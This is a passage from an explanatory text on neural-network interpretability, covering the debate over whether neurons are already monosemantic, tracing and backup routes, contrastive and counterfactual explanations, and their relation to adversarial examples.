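If networks work like this, people have to untangle them with a second model, such as a transcoder, before studying them. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire who had helped find the early evidence for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread that evidence. He presents the piece as an informal essay and a working hypothesis. It revisits a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a representation of cars seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were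 storing it there to recover later. But no later neuron reads that combination, and Cammarata says he knows of no other published circuit that would be the right kind of evidence.

He blames the unreadable last layer of InceptionV1 on faults in the architecture and on weak tools. After improving the architecture while keeping the size and training data the same, he found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also describes a pattern he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related things during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily mistake this for an arbitrary mixture.

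For language models, Cammarata's evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can activate positively or negatively, and he counts these two poles separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He says the new figure depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

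### What the neuron studies measured

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments from Goodfire on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 2.9%.

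The researchers then had AI agents study neurons and write short descriptions of them. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's activation on each token. Substituting these simulated values for a removed neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

The 73% is harder to reach than the 95%, because the description has to give roughly the right activation strength at each token, whereas a vague description such as "sports" will separate most sports articles from random passages. The simulation result covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that these are the ones that matter, because neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their range.

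Much of the mixing may occur at weak activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, a 2026 study of several language models, found that even the neurons most closely tied to a concept were consistently polysemantic, but that different concepts tended to produce different ranges of activation, with little overlap. Such a neuron could represent one concept when it fires strongly and several others when it fires weakly, which would fit both sets of results.

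In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the model instead of what makes them fire. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. In their example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely as the next token.

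Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not confirm Cammarata's 90%, because his figure describes what a neuron does across many texts, while theirs describes what it contributes on a single occasion. A neuron that served two unrelated purposes on different occasions would count against his claim but might not count against theirs.

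*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons chosen with the help of their descriptions usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These results are evidence that the descriptions are at least partly accurate, since they were useful for tasks other than describing neurons.

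### Readable parts and long routes

A route can still be too long to follow when every neuron on it is readable. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models. Instead of fixing the share of neurons to keep, the study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In every family of ordinary models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

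| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At ten seconds per description, a person would need about 33 days of nonstop reading to get through the 286,000 neurons behind one token in the largest Gemma model. The share of neurons behind a token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma family, well above Goodfire's 7.8%. Goodfire's figure also leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the same model's active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together could reduce this to 12% with the same limit on the rise in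 loss.

These counts overstate the length of the route for most questions, because they show how many neurons are needed to keep all of a model's predictions nearly intact, whereas an auditor usually wants to explain one choice. In earlier work, which inneratom-ai credits as a foundation, the research lab Transluce found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model used a singular or a plural verb. The study also doesn't test Cammarata's 90%, since it counts neurons without examining what they mean. Its author plans a labelling study to do that.

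Other researchers objected to Cammarata's essay within days. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture. Nanda also objects, in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), that the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

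Potts's objection predates the November experiments and is weaker now. Hilton's figure can be reconciled with Cammarata's, because one can know what most neurons respond to and still understand very little of how they work together, just as a full wiring map of the MOS 6502 chip does not by itself reveal its functional blocks. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

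The choice of texts could also affect the results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want to interpret models largely to anticipate their behaviour in unusual situations, and suggests repeating Goodfire's tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. A description that holds for ordinary text may fail on these inputs, where an auditor would most need it.

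Even if the neurons are free of superposition, the residual stream that connects them may not be. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream because information needs to be compressed much more there than in the neurons. She thinks superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, a person could read what each neuron detects and what it adds to the stream, but would still have trouble working out which earlier neurons a later one depends on.

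Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, has moved away from trying to describe whole models in this way. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activations and investigating why models misbehaved. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. This makes internal evidence more valuable, even when it doesn't trace the full route.

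### When a sufficient path is not the path used

Showing that a path is enough to produce an output does not show that the network used that path, though tracing studies often argue this way. In the four-neuron network above, a and c are enough to give 1, but the network used b and d.

The opposite test, removing a neuron to see whether the output changes, can fail in the same network. If someone removes only b, d falls to 0, but c switches on and the output stays at 1. b then appears not to matter, although the whole output had passed through it. Occlusion has the same problem with the loan applicant who has both income and savings, except that in this network the substitute, c, becomes active only after b is removed.

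Real networks have such backup routes. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When they switched off these heads, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had previously contributed little took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, describes similar compensation between layers in a larger model. That model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training and might otherwise have explained the compensation.

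Models also seem to recall a fact by several routes. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person could still interpret them, but no single neuron was the route.

One way to deal with backups is to hold the other neurons at the values they had in the original run. In the small network, removing b while holding c at 0 makes the output fall to 0, which reveals b's role. This shows whether the output passed through b on this occasion, which is useful for understanding how a decision came about. An engineer who wants to disable a behaviour instead needs to know whether the output would have been different without b, and can find out by removing b and leaving c free to respond. A drawback of holding neurons fixed is that it puts the network into a state it would never reach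 by itself.

Interventions do not always narrow the possible explanations to one either. Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) with networks small enough to search completely, which computed whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have many interpretations that all fitted what its neurons did. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, which means that no amount of such evidence determines one answer.

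A neat circuit may also reflect the tracing method more than the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance. Several interpretability methods, including some based on interventions, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. If a tracing method finds an equally convincing circuit in an untrained network, the circuit it finds in the trained one is not evidence of how that network works. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

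The Dallas example does well by some of these standards. The Texas units were active when the model processed the original sentence, unlike the neurons that pruning can switch on, and replacing them produced the capitals that the two-step account predicts. An account with only the memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not predict "Sacramento". The evidence is weaker for the rest of the graph. A transcoder of another size might divide "Texas" among several units or merge it with neighbouring states, which would change the graph's nodes and arrows for the same sentence.

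## Why this output rather than that one

Tracing a network's steps can produce far more detail than a question requires. Someone who asks why a language model answered "Austin" may only want to know why it did not answer "Dallas". A contrastive explanation compares the output with an alternative and leaves out whatever supports both equally. The idea comes from research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other.

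### Fact and foil

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) considers the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The person asking may wonder why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window instead, or why Michael didn't open the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to the first question. It is a poor answer for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot is just as good a reason for that. Miller calls the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil".

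He takes these terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*). In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), Lipton proposed the difference condition, which requires an explanation of why P happened rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. Another of his papers, *Making a Difference*, applies this condition to the philosopher David Lewis's choice to go to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. An invitation from Monash explains the choice only if Oxford did not invite him too. Lewis's wish to be among friends does not explain it, because he had good friends at both.

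A foil also makes an answer more useful. A full list of the causes of a car's black smoke would include much of what makes the engine run, and removing one of those causes might only stop the car. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally directs attention to the fault.

Miller reviews experiments that support this account of how people select causes. In an example he takes from Hilton and Slugoski, faulty seals seem to explain the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger better than the oxygen in the atmosphere, which was present at every other launch too. He concludes that people always ask for contrastive explanations, even when they leave the foil unstated. He also reports an objection from Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some questions have no foil, and that a person who asks one out of curiosity wants the unbroken chain of causes. An auditor who wants the whole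 route from an application to an approval is asking such a question.

Lipton conceded that fact and foil seldom differ in only one cause, and he left open what an explanation should do when they differ in several. In a network, hundreds of input features may favour the fact while hundreds of others favour the foil, so most contrastive methods give each feature a score.

### Subtracting the foil

Suppose a network computes three logits, P = 3x₁ + x₂, Q = 3x₁ − x₂ and R = x₂. For the input (1, 1) they are 4, 2 and 1, so the output is P. Gradient times input gives these scores:

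| Question | Quantity to explain | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why P? | P = 3x₁ + x₂ | 3 | 1 |
| Why P rather than Q? | P − Q = 2x₂ | 0 | 2 |
| Why P rather than R? | P − R = 3x₁ | 3 | 0 |

The most important feature for P alone is x₁, with a score of 3, but it also raises Q's logit by 3. Because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, x₁ contributes nothing to the choice between P and Q. Setting x₁ to 0 still leaves P ahead of Q by 2, while setting x₂ to 0 makes their logits equal.

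With any attribution method that satisfies the linearity axiom, we can answer a contrastive question by subtracting the foil's scores from the fact's. This doesn't change the explanation in the loan model, because refusal is the only alternative to approval and a single output determines the decision.

### Heatmaps for a chosen foil

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) adapts Grad-CAM to take a foil. The method calculates the training loss as if the foil were the correct label, then weights the feature maps by the gradient of that loss instead of the gradient of the class's logit. When the network is almost certain of its prediction P, this gradient is nearly the same as the gradient of P's logit minus the logit of the foil Q.

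One of their photographs shows a spoonbill, a pink wading bird. The ordinary Grad-CAM map highlights its body, while the map for "rather than flamingo" highlights its neck. A later article, *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022), adds a map for "rather than fox", which highlights the whole bird. For a bull mastiff, the foil "boxer" highlights the snout. For a car, comparing convertible with coupé highlights the roof.

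However, the choice of foil often makes little difference. The network in the bull mastiff example recognises 1,000 classes, so each photograph has 999 possible foils, and most of them give about the same map. For example, the dog's face distinguishes it from both a golf ball and a minibus. The method is most informative when the two classes look alike.

Prabhushankar and colleagues supported their method with example pictures and did not measure its faithfulness. The spoonbill map only marks a region, and the researchers supply the reason, that a flamingo's neck is longer and S-shaped. The network might instead be responding to the colour of the neck or the water behind it.

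### Why a model chose one word

A language model selects each token from tens of thousands, and each selection determines several things at once, such as grammar, tense and meaning. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) use the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from". That token explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". The contrastive version, which explains why the model predicted "barking" rather than a given alternative, highlights "dog" when the alternative is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking".

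Yin and Neubig made contrastive versions of three methods: the size of the gradient, gradient times input, and erasure, which replaces a token's vector with zeros. The contrastive erasure score is the drop in the fact's logit minus the drop in the foil's. If erasing "dog" lowers the logit of the fact, "barking", by 4 and that of the foil, "crying", by 1, the score of "dog" is 3. If erasing "from" lowers both logits by 5, the score of "from" is 0.

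The tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". "Teenagers" determines which ending is grammatical, so the tests measured how high each method ranked that word. Across 12 types of sentence and two models, the contrastive versions generally ranked the decisive word higher than the ordinary versions, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to be greater when the decisive word was further from the predicted word.

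This test assumes that the models use the word that grammar requires. If GPT-2 chose "themselves" because of some other cue, a faithful explanation would do badly. Another of Yin and Neubig's experiments does not need a right answer in advance. They took frequent words as facts, compared each with 10,000 foils, and grouped the foils automatically by how similar their explanations were. For the fact "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and their variants. For "man", one group contained mostly lifeless things, such as "ship", "glass" and "sugar". GPT-2 therefore seems to draw on similar parts of a text to rule out words of the same kind, a more general finding than an explanation of one prediction.

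### Keeping only what separates two classes

The subtraction can also take place inside the network. The last layer of a classifier multiplies a vector h, which represents the input, by one list of weights per class. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, subtract the foil's weights from the fact's to get a direction u, and keep only the part of h that lies along it:

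C(h) = u (u · h) / (u · u)

In the three-logit example, the weights are (3, 1) for P and (3, −1) for Q, so u is (0, 2). With h = (1, 1), u · h is 2 and u · u is 4, which gives C(h) = (0, 1). The projection removes x₁ and keeps x₂, and P still leads Q by 2.

Jacovi and colleagues find out what the remaining part depends on by removing a word or a concept and measuring how much the fact's share of the combined probability of the fact and the foil changes. They first tested the method by planting artificial marker words in the training data to separate particular classes. The method correctly ranked these markers highest.

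They then studied a model that reads two sentences and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Such models tend to answer "entailment" when all the important words of the second sentence also occur in the first. Removing this information changed the share of "entailment" by 0.433 against "neutral" but only 0.006 against "contradiction". The model was using word overlap to rule out "neutral" but hardly at all to rule out "contradiction", and a single importance score for overlap would hide this difference.

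Another model predicted people's occupations from short biographies. Removing information about gender had its largest effect on the choice of "paralegal" over "attorney", a change of 0.804. The next largest was 0.225, for "professor" over "teacher". In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men. Biographies of both mention legal work, so an explanation of "paralegal" alone could consist largely of legal terms and not reveal the bias.

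A small change in the share is harder to interpret, because the technique for removing a concept deletes only what a linear test can detect in the last layer. The network may have used the concept earlier or in another form. When Jacovi and colleagues tried the technique on negation words, the results were inconclusive, so they had to rewrite sentences by hand instead. The rewritten sentences showed that the model treats negation as evidence for "contradiction" mainly when the alternative is "entailment".

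They also noticed that an explanation with no stated foil usually picked out the same words as one of the contrastive explanations, so it may have a hidden foil. The mathematics supports this for explanations of a probability. The gradient of the logarithm of P's probability is the sum of the contrasts between P and every other class, each weighted by the other class's probability. In the three-logit example, Q has a probability of 11% and R of 4%, so the contrast with Q has more weight, and x₂ scores higher than x₁ (0.23 against 0.13). A user who sees only these two scores cannot tell that they mostly reflect the contrast with Q.

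### What is missing from the input

Doctors often explain a diagnosis partly by what a patient does not have. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) call such an absence a pertinent negative. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough by itself to produce the same output. In an image of a handwritten 3, the pertinent positive is a set of pixels that still looks like a 3, and the pertinent negative is the absence of a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the 3 into a 5.

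To find a pertinent negative, a program looks for the addition δ to the input x that makes this total as small as possible:

c · f(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The first term penalises additions that leave the class unchanged. The next two keep the addition small and confined to a few pixels. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so this term discourages inputs unlike the training images. A similar search finds pertinent positives, small parts of the input that are enough to keep the class. For the loan applicant at (1, 1), an income of 0.25 with no savings is one such part. This applicant has no pertinent negative because both inputs are already at their maximum.

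The method, not the user, chooses the foil by taking whichever class it can reach with the smallest addition to the input. In Dhurandhar and colleagues' tests, a network rated one invoice medium risk. The method explained why the invoice was not high risk, because high risk was closer than low risk. That explanation would not have helped a supplier who wanted to know why the invoice was not low risk.

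Experts reviewed explanations for 45 invoices and accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, compared with 88.2% of the explanations from layer-wise relevance propagation and 86.6% of those from LIME. The gap between pertinent positives and layer-wise relevance propagation amounts to about one invoice. These figures measure how plausible the experts found the explanations. Dhurandhar and colleagues also report that the pertinent positives always kept the predicted class and the pertinent negatives always changed it. This confirms that the search worked, but the search was designed to return only results with those effects.

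*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, which is a changed input that produces a different output.

### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

Rules can be contrastive too. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (2018) trains a simpler model to tell the fact from the foil, extracts rules for each, and reports the conditions in the foil's rules that are missing from the fact's. Because the rules come from the simpler model, they may not hold for the original one.

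Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, use logic to get answers that are certain to hold. They define two kinds of set:

- A **sufficient set** is a minimal group of features that guarantees the output if they keep their values, whatever values the others take. (Ignatiev and colleagues call it an abductive explanation.)
- A **contrastive set** is a minimal group of features that can change the output if they alone are free to vary.

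The loan model has these sets:

| Applicant | Decision | Sufficient sets | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | approve | {x₁}, {x₂} | {x₁, x₂} |
| (1, 0) | approve | {x₁} | {x₁} |
| (0, 1) | approve | {x₂} | {x₂} |
| (0, 0) | refuse | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁}, {x₂} |

Full income or full savings alone guarantees approval, so only a change to both can reverse the decision for the applicant at (1, 1). Occlusion changes one input at a time, so it gave both a score of zero.

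The two kinds of set determine each other. A contrastive set must contain at least one feature from every sufficient set, because otherwise some sufficient set would stay intact and guarantee the output. The contrastive sets are exactly the minimal groups that meet this requirement, and the sufficient sets are exactly the minimal groups that contain at least one feature from every contrastive set. Suppose a lender requires an income plus either savings or a guarantor, and an applicant has all three. The sufficient sets are {income, savings} and {income, guarantor}. The minimal groups that contain a feature from both are {income} and {savings, guarantor}, so the applicant would lose the loan by losing either the income or both the savings and the guarantor. Mathematicians call this relation minimal hitting set duality, and a program that has found all the sets of one kind can use it to work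 out the other.

The duality applies only to the question "why not anything else?" If the user names a particular foil, a program can still find a contrastive set. It lets every feature vary, then fixes features at their actual values one at a time, leaving a feature free if fixing it would rule out the foil. The features left free at the end form the contrastive set.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested their method on models made of many decision trees, not on neural networks. One of these models learned to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. Many contrastive sets consisted of a single pixel at the edge of the image, so changing that pixel alone could reverse the decision. The generator sometimes left grey pixels at the edges, and the model had learned to rely on them. SHAP also gave high scores to edge pixels, but its heatmap did not show why they mattered. On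 average, 40% of SHAP's top pixels also appeared in the smallest contrastive sets, compared with about 8% expected by chance.

Even with a guarantee, one output can have many correct explanations. For a model trained on a German credit dataset, applicants had an average of 59 sufficient sets and 67 contrastive sets each, so someone still has to decide which to show. The guarantees also cover every combination of feature values, including off-distribution inputs that no applicant would submit. A feature may therefore appear in a sufficient set only to rule out cases that never occur.

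### Choosing the foil

All these methods give different answers for different foils, and a poorly chosen foil can hide an important feature. If x₁ in the three-logit example were a feature that lenders are legally barred from using, comparing P with Q would give it a score of zero, even though P beats R entirely because of it. An auditor would have to check several foils, and a network with 1,000 classes has 999 for each input.

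Users may not say which foil they have in mind. Miller suggests that a system could ask them, or guess the foil from what they would have considered normal, but he accepts that asking may be infeasible. Treating the foil as "not P" does not help much because, by Lipton's argument, the answer then has to include all the causes of P.

Finding a foil can be difficult even for researchers. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines mistakes that language models make on standard benchmarks, comparing the token at which an answer went wrong with one that should have been there. Under a strict criterion, no valid alternative token could be found for 37.7% of the failures on mathematics problems and 67.3% of those on a test of following instructions. A long answer can go wrong without any one word being the mistake. Where a foil did exist, the exact choice mattered less: in 12 cases with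 other plausible token pairs, switching pairs left an average of 7.5 of the ten most important input tokens unchanged.

A good foil makes the question precise, but it does not fix a flawed attribution method or make different methods agree. Suppose the loan model had two logits, f for approval and 1 − f for refusal. For the applicant at (1, 1), the gradient of each is (0, 0), so the contrastive gradient is also (0, 0), and saturation still hides the role of income and savings. With (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives contrastive scores of 4/3 and 2/3, while Shapley values give 1 and 1.

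## The smallest change that alters the output

An applicant whom a bank has turned down for a loan might find it helpful to learn that the bank would have approved it if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. A score for each input may be less useful to her. The statement about her income is a counterfactual explanation, which gives a changed input, close to the original, for which the network produces a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who use this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue that a person can learn what would have changed a decision without an explanation of how the network works.

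Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation should help a person understand a decision, contest it or act differently next time. A full account of a modern network's inner logic may never be usable by a layperson, because the network has millions of weights and people can hold about seven items in working memory. A counterfactual describes how a lender's decision depends on facts about the applicant, and she can use it for these purposes without the lender publishing its model. Wachter and colleagues had European data-protection law in mind, but the method works for any network that a program can query.

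### Two terms and a search

To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the network's weights fixed and looks for the input x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input and y′ is the output the person asks about. The first term measures how far the output for x′ is from y′, and the second measures how far x′ is from x. The number λ sets the weight of the first term. If λ is too small, the search returns a change that doesn't reach y′, so the program raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough.

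The model refuses the loan applicant at (0, 0). The target output is 0.5, and the distance is the sum of the changes to income and savings. With λ = 1, the best x′ has an income of 0.125 and an output of only 0.25. With λ = 10, the income is 0.2375 and the output is 0.475. As λ grows, the income approaches 0.25, which is just enough for approval.

The optimisers that train networks can also do this search, by adjusting the input instead of the weights. They can get stuck where the gradient is zero. For the applicant at (1, 1), the loan model's gradient is (0, 0), so a search that starts from her data has no slope to follow towards a refusal. Wachter and colleagues start each run from different random values and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

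### What counts as small

The loan model refuses an application when 2x₁ + x₂ is below 0.5. Suppose the applicant at (1, 1) asks what smallest change would have lost her the loan, and neither input can go below 0. If changes to income (x₁) and savings (x₂) count equally, the nearest point on the boundary is (0, 0.5), a total change of 1.5. If a change in income counts three times as much as the same change in savings, the total change is 3.5 for (0, 0.5) and 3.25 for (0.25, 0), so (0.25, 0) is now the nearest point. The explanation therefore changes from losing all her income and half her savings to losing all her savings and three quarters of her income. Both explanations are correct, because the network does not determine how to weigh a change in income against a change in savings.

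The smallest change also depends on how distance is measured. For the refused applicant at (0, 0), minimizing the sum of the absolute changes leads to (0.25, 0), which alters only income. Minimizing the straight-line distance leads to (0.2, 0.1), which alters both features. Wachter and colleagues prefer the sum because it tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to explain. They also divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of its values from their median, so that a change counts as large only relative to how much people usually differ on that feature.

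They show what is at stake with a small network that predicts law students' first-year marks from their earlier grade average, their entrance test score and their race. For one student with an above-average prediction, they asked what would have made the prediction average:

| Distance used | Grade average | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| (student's actual values) | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared changes | −1.6 | 45.9 |
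| Squared changes, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Added changes, scaled by median absolute deviation | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The first answer is impossible, since nobody has a negative grade average. Grades vary over a much narrower range than test scores, so without scaling, even a large change in grades counts as small.

The search also gave race meaningless values such as −0.3, although the data recorded it only as 0 for white or 1 for black. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search once with each value and kept the closer result. The counterfactuals always changed race to white for the black students in their examples, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race, but never changed race for the white students. The same network produced both results, so a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged doesn't show that the feature was irrelevant.

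The nearest change may also be one that the person cannot make. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several counterfactuals, chosen by taking into account what they can change. Someone has to choose them, and a lender could choose counterfactuals that don't mention race.

### True at one point

Anyone with access to the network can test a counterfactual by running the network on the changed input. If the output changes, the explanation is true of the network at that point, without axioms or a surrogate model. Few other explanations achieve this narrow kind of faithfulness.

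A counterfactual may still explain little about why the original output arose. The point (0, 0.5) doesn't show that the applicant at (1, 1) would have got the loan on her savings alone. A counterfactual also can't distinguish the networks f₁ and f₂, which reach the same outputs by different steps.

The smallest change that alters the output may also reveal nothing about nearby inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines when an explanation is informative. Suppose an applicant knows what class of function the bank uses and the output for her own application. Many functions in that class fit what she knows, and an explanation is informative if it narrows down what those functions can output for other applications. Formally, for n other inputs drawn at random, there must be a probability above zero that the functions fitting both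 the output and the explanation can produce fewer patterns of outputs on those inputs than the functions fitting the output alone.

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual not guaranteed to be the nearest is uninformative by this definition if the function could be any continuous function, any differentiable function or any decision tree of unlimited depth. A continuous function can pass through any finite set of points, so fixing its value at one more point doesn't restrict its values at the others. An applicant who learns that an income of 0.25 would have been enough cannot even infer that 0.26 would have been enough too. Any finite number of such counterfactuals is equally uninformative.

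Two kinds of extra knowledge let us infer the output for other inputs from a counterfactual. The first is proof that the counterfactual is the nearest one, since every closer input must then keep the original output. For the applicant at (0, 0), the nearest approval requires a total change of 0.25, so the model refuses everyone whose income and savings add up to less than 0.25. The second is knowledge that the function is simple, for example that its output cannot change faster than a known rate. The loan model's output never changes by more than 2 per unit of income, so if a counterfactual has an output of 0.7, applicants with the same savings and an income within 0.1 of the counterfactual's also get the loan.

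The theorem sets a demanding standard because it is about what a person could rule out with certainty while knowing almost nothing about the function. Real networks are seldom as erratic as the functions in the proof, and Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging, where an engineer can try more inputs. An applicant who spends two years saving towards a target can't test alternatives in this way.

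### Explanation cards

One remedy is to supply the missing knowledge along with the explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. She works out that if she earned $5,000 more a year, she could save the money by age 34. Her plan assumes that the advice also holds for someone two years older with a higher income. She may also assume that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good, and that the bank gives similar people the same advice.

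Going beyond a suggested change can undo its effect on the prediction. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with income data and a model made of 20 decision trees. Working the suggested hours changes the model's prediction, but working longer hours changes it back.

An explanation card gives the counterfactual and the range of inputs over which it holds. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if it lies inside a box, defined by a range for each feature, in which every input gets the new output. In the loan model, an income of 0.3 lies inside such a box, because the model approves everyone with an income above 0.25, whatever their savings. A counterfactual is also informative if the same change works for every input in a box around the original input. A guarantee that further increases in one feature will not reverse the new output is not enough on its own.

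The advice on their sample card, which comes from a model trained on German credit data, is to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. The advice holds as long as the savings stay above 100 marks and the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. A sensible person would be unlikely to guess the condition about the checking account, so someone given the counterfactual without its conditions might open both accounts and be refused the loan again.

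Günther and colleagues read these ranges off a single decision tree, where each leaf is already a box. A deep network has no such leaves, so the bank would have to find the ranges another way. The box may also be tiny, but then the applicant at least gets a warning from the card. Günther and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether cards reduce misunderstandings.

### The kinship with adversarial examples

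The smallest change that alters an image network's output is often one that no person would notice, and the changed image is then called an adversarial example. DeepFool, one method of making adversarial examples, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its label. Wachter and colleagues call such a change "a counterfactual by a different name".

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, agrees that both come from the same optimisation problem, but notes that an adversarial example has to make the network wrong, while a counterfactual only has to change its output. A counterfactual should also be as close to the original as possible, which isn't necessary for an adversarial example as long as it still deceives. In his example, an applicant could get a loan by earning €5,000 more a year and having one loan fewer,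 or by falsely claiming to have two more pets. The false claim is an attack, but an auditor might learn more from it because it shows that the model takes pets into account.

Whether imperceptible changes to an image explain anything depends on why they alter the network's output, and Freiesleben describes several rival theories. According to one, adversarial examples lie in rare pockets of the input space that contain no training or test images. According to another, by Ilyas and colleagues, the changes affect patterns that do predict the label but that people don't use. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a faint speckle that changes the label is a faithful counterfactual, and its only fault is that people can't make sense of it.

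### Keeping the change realistic

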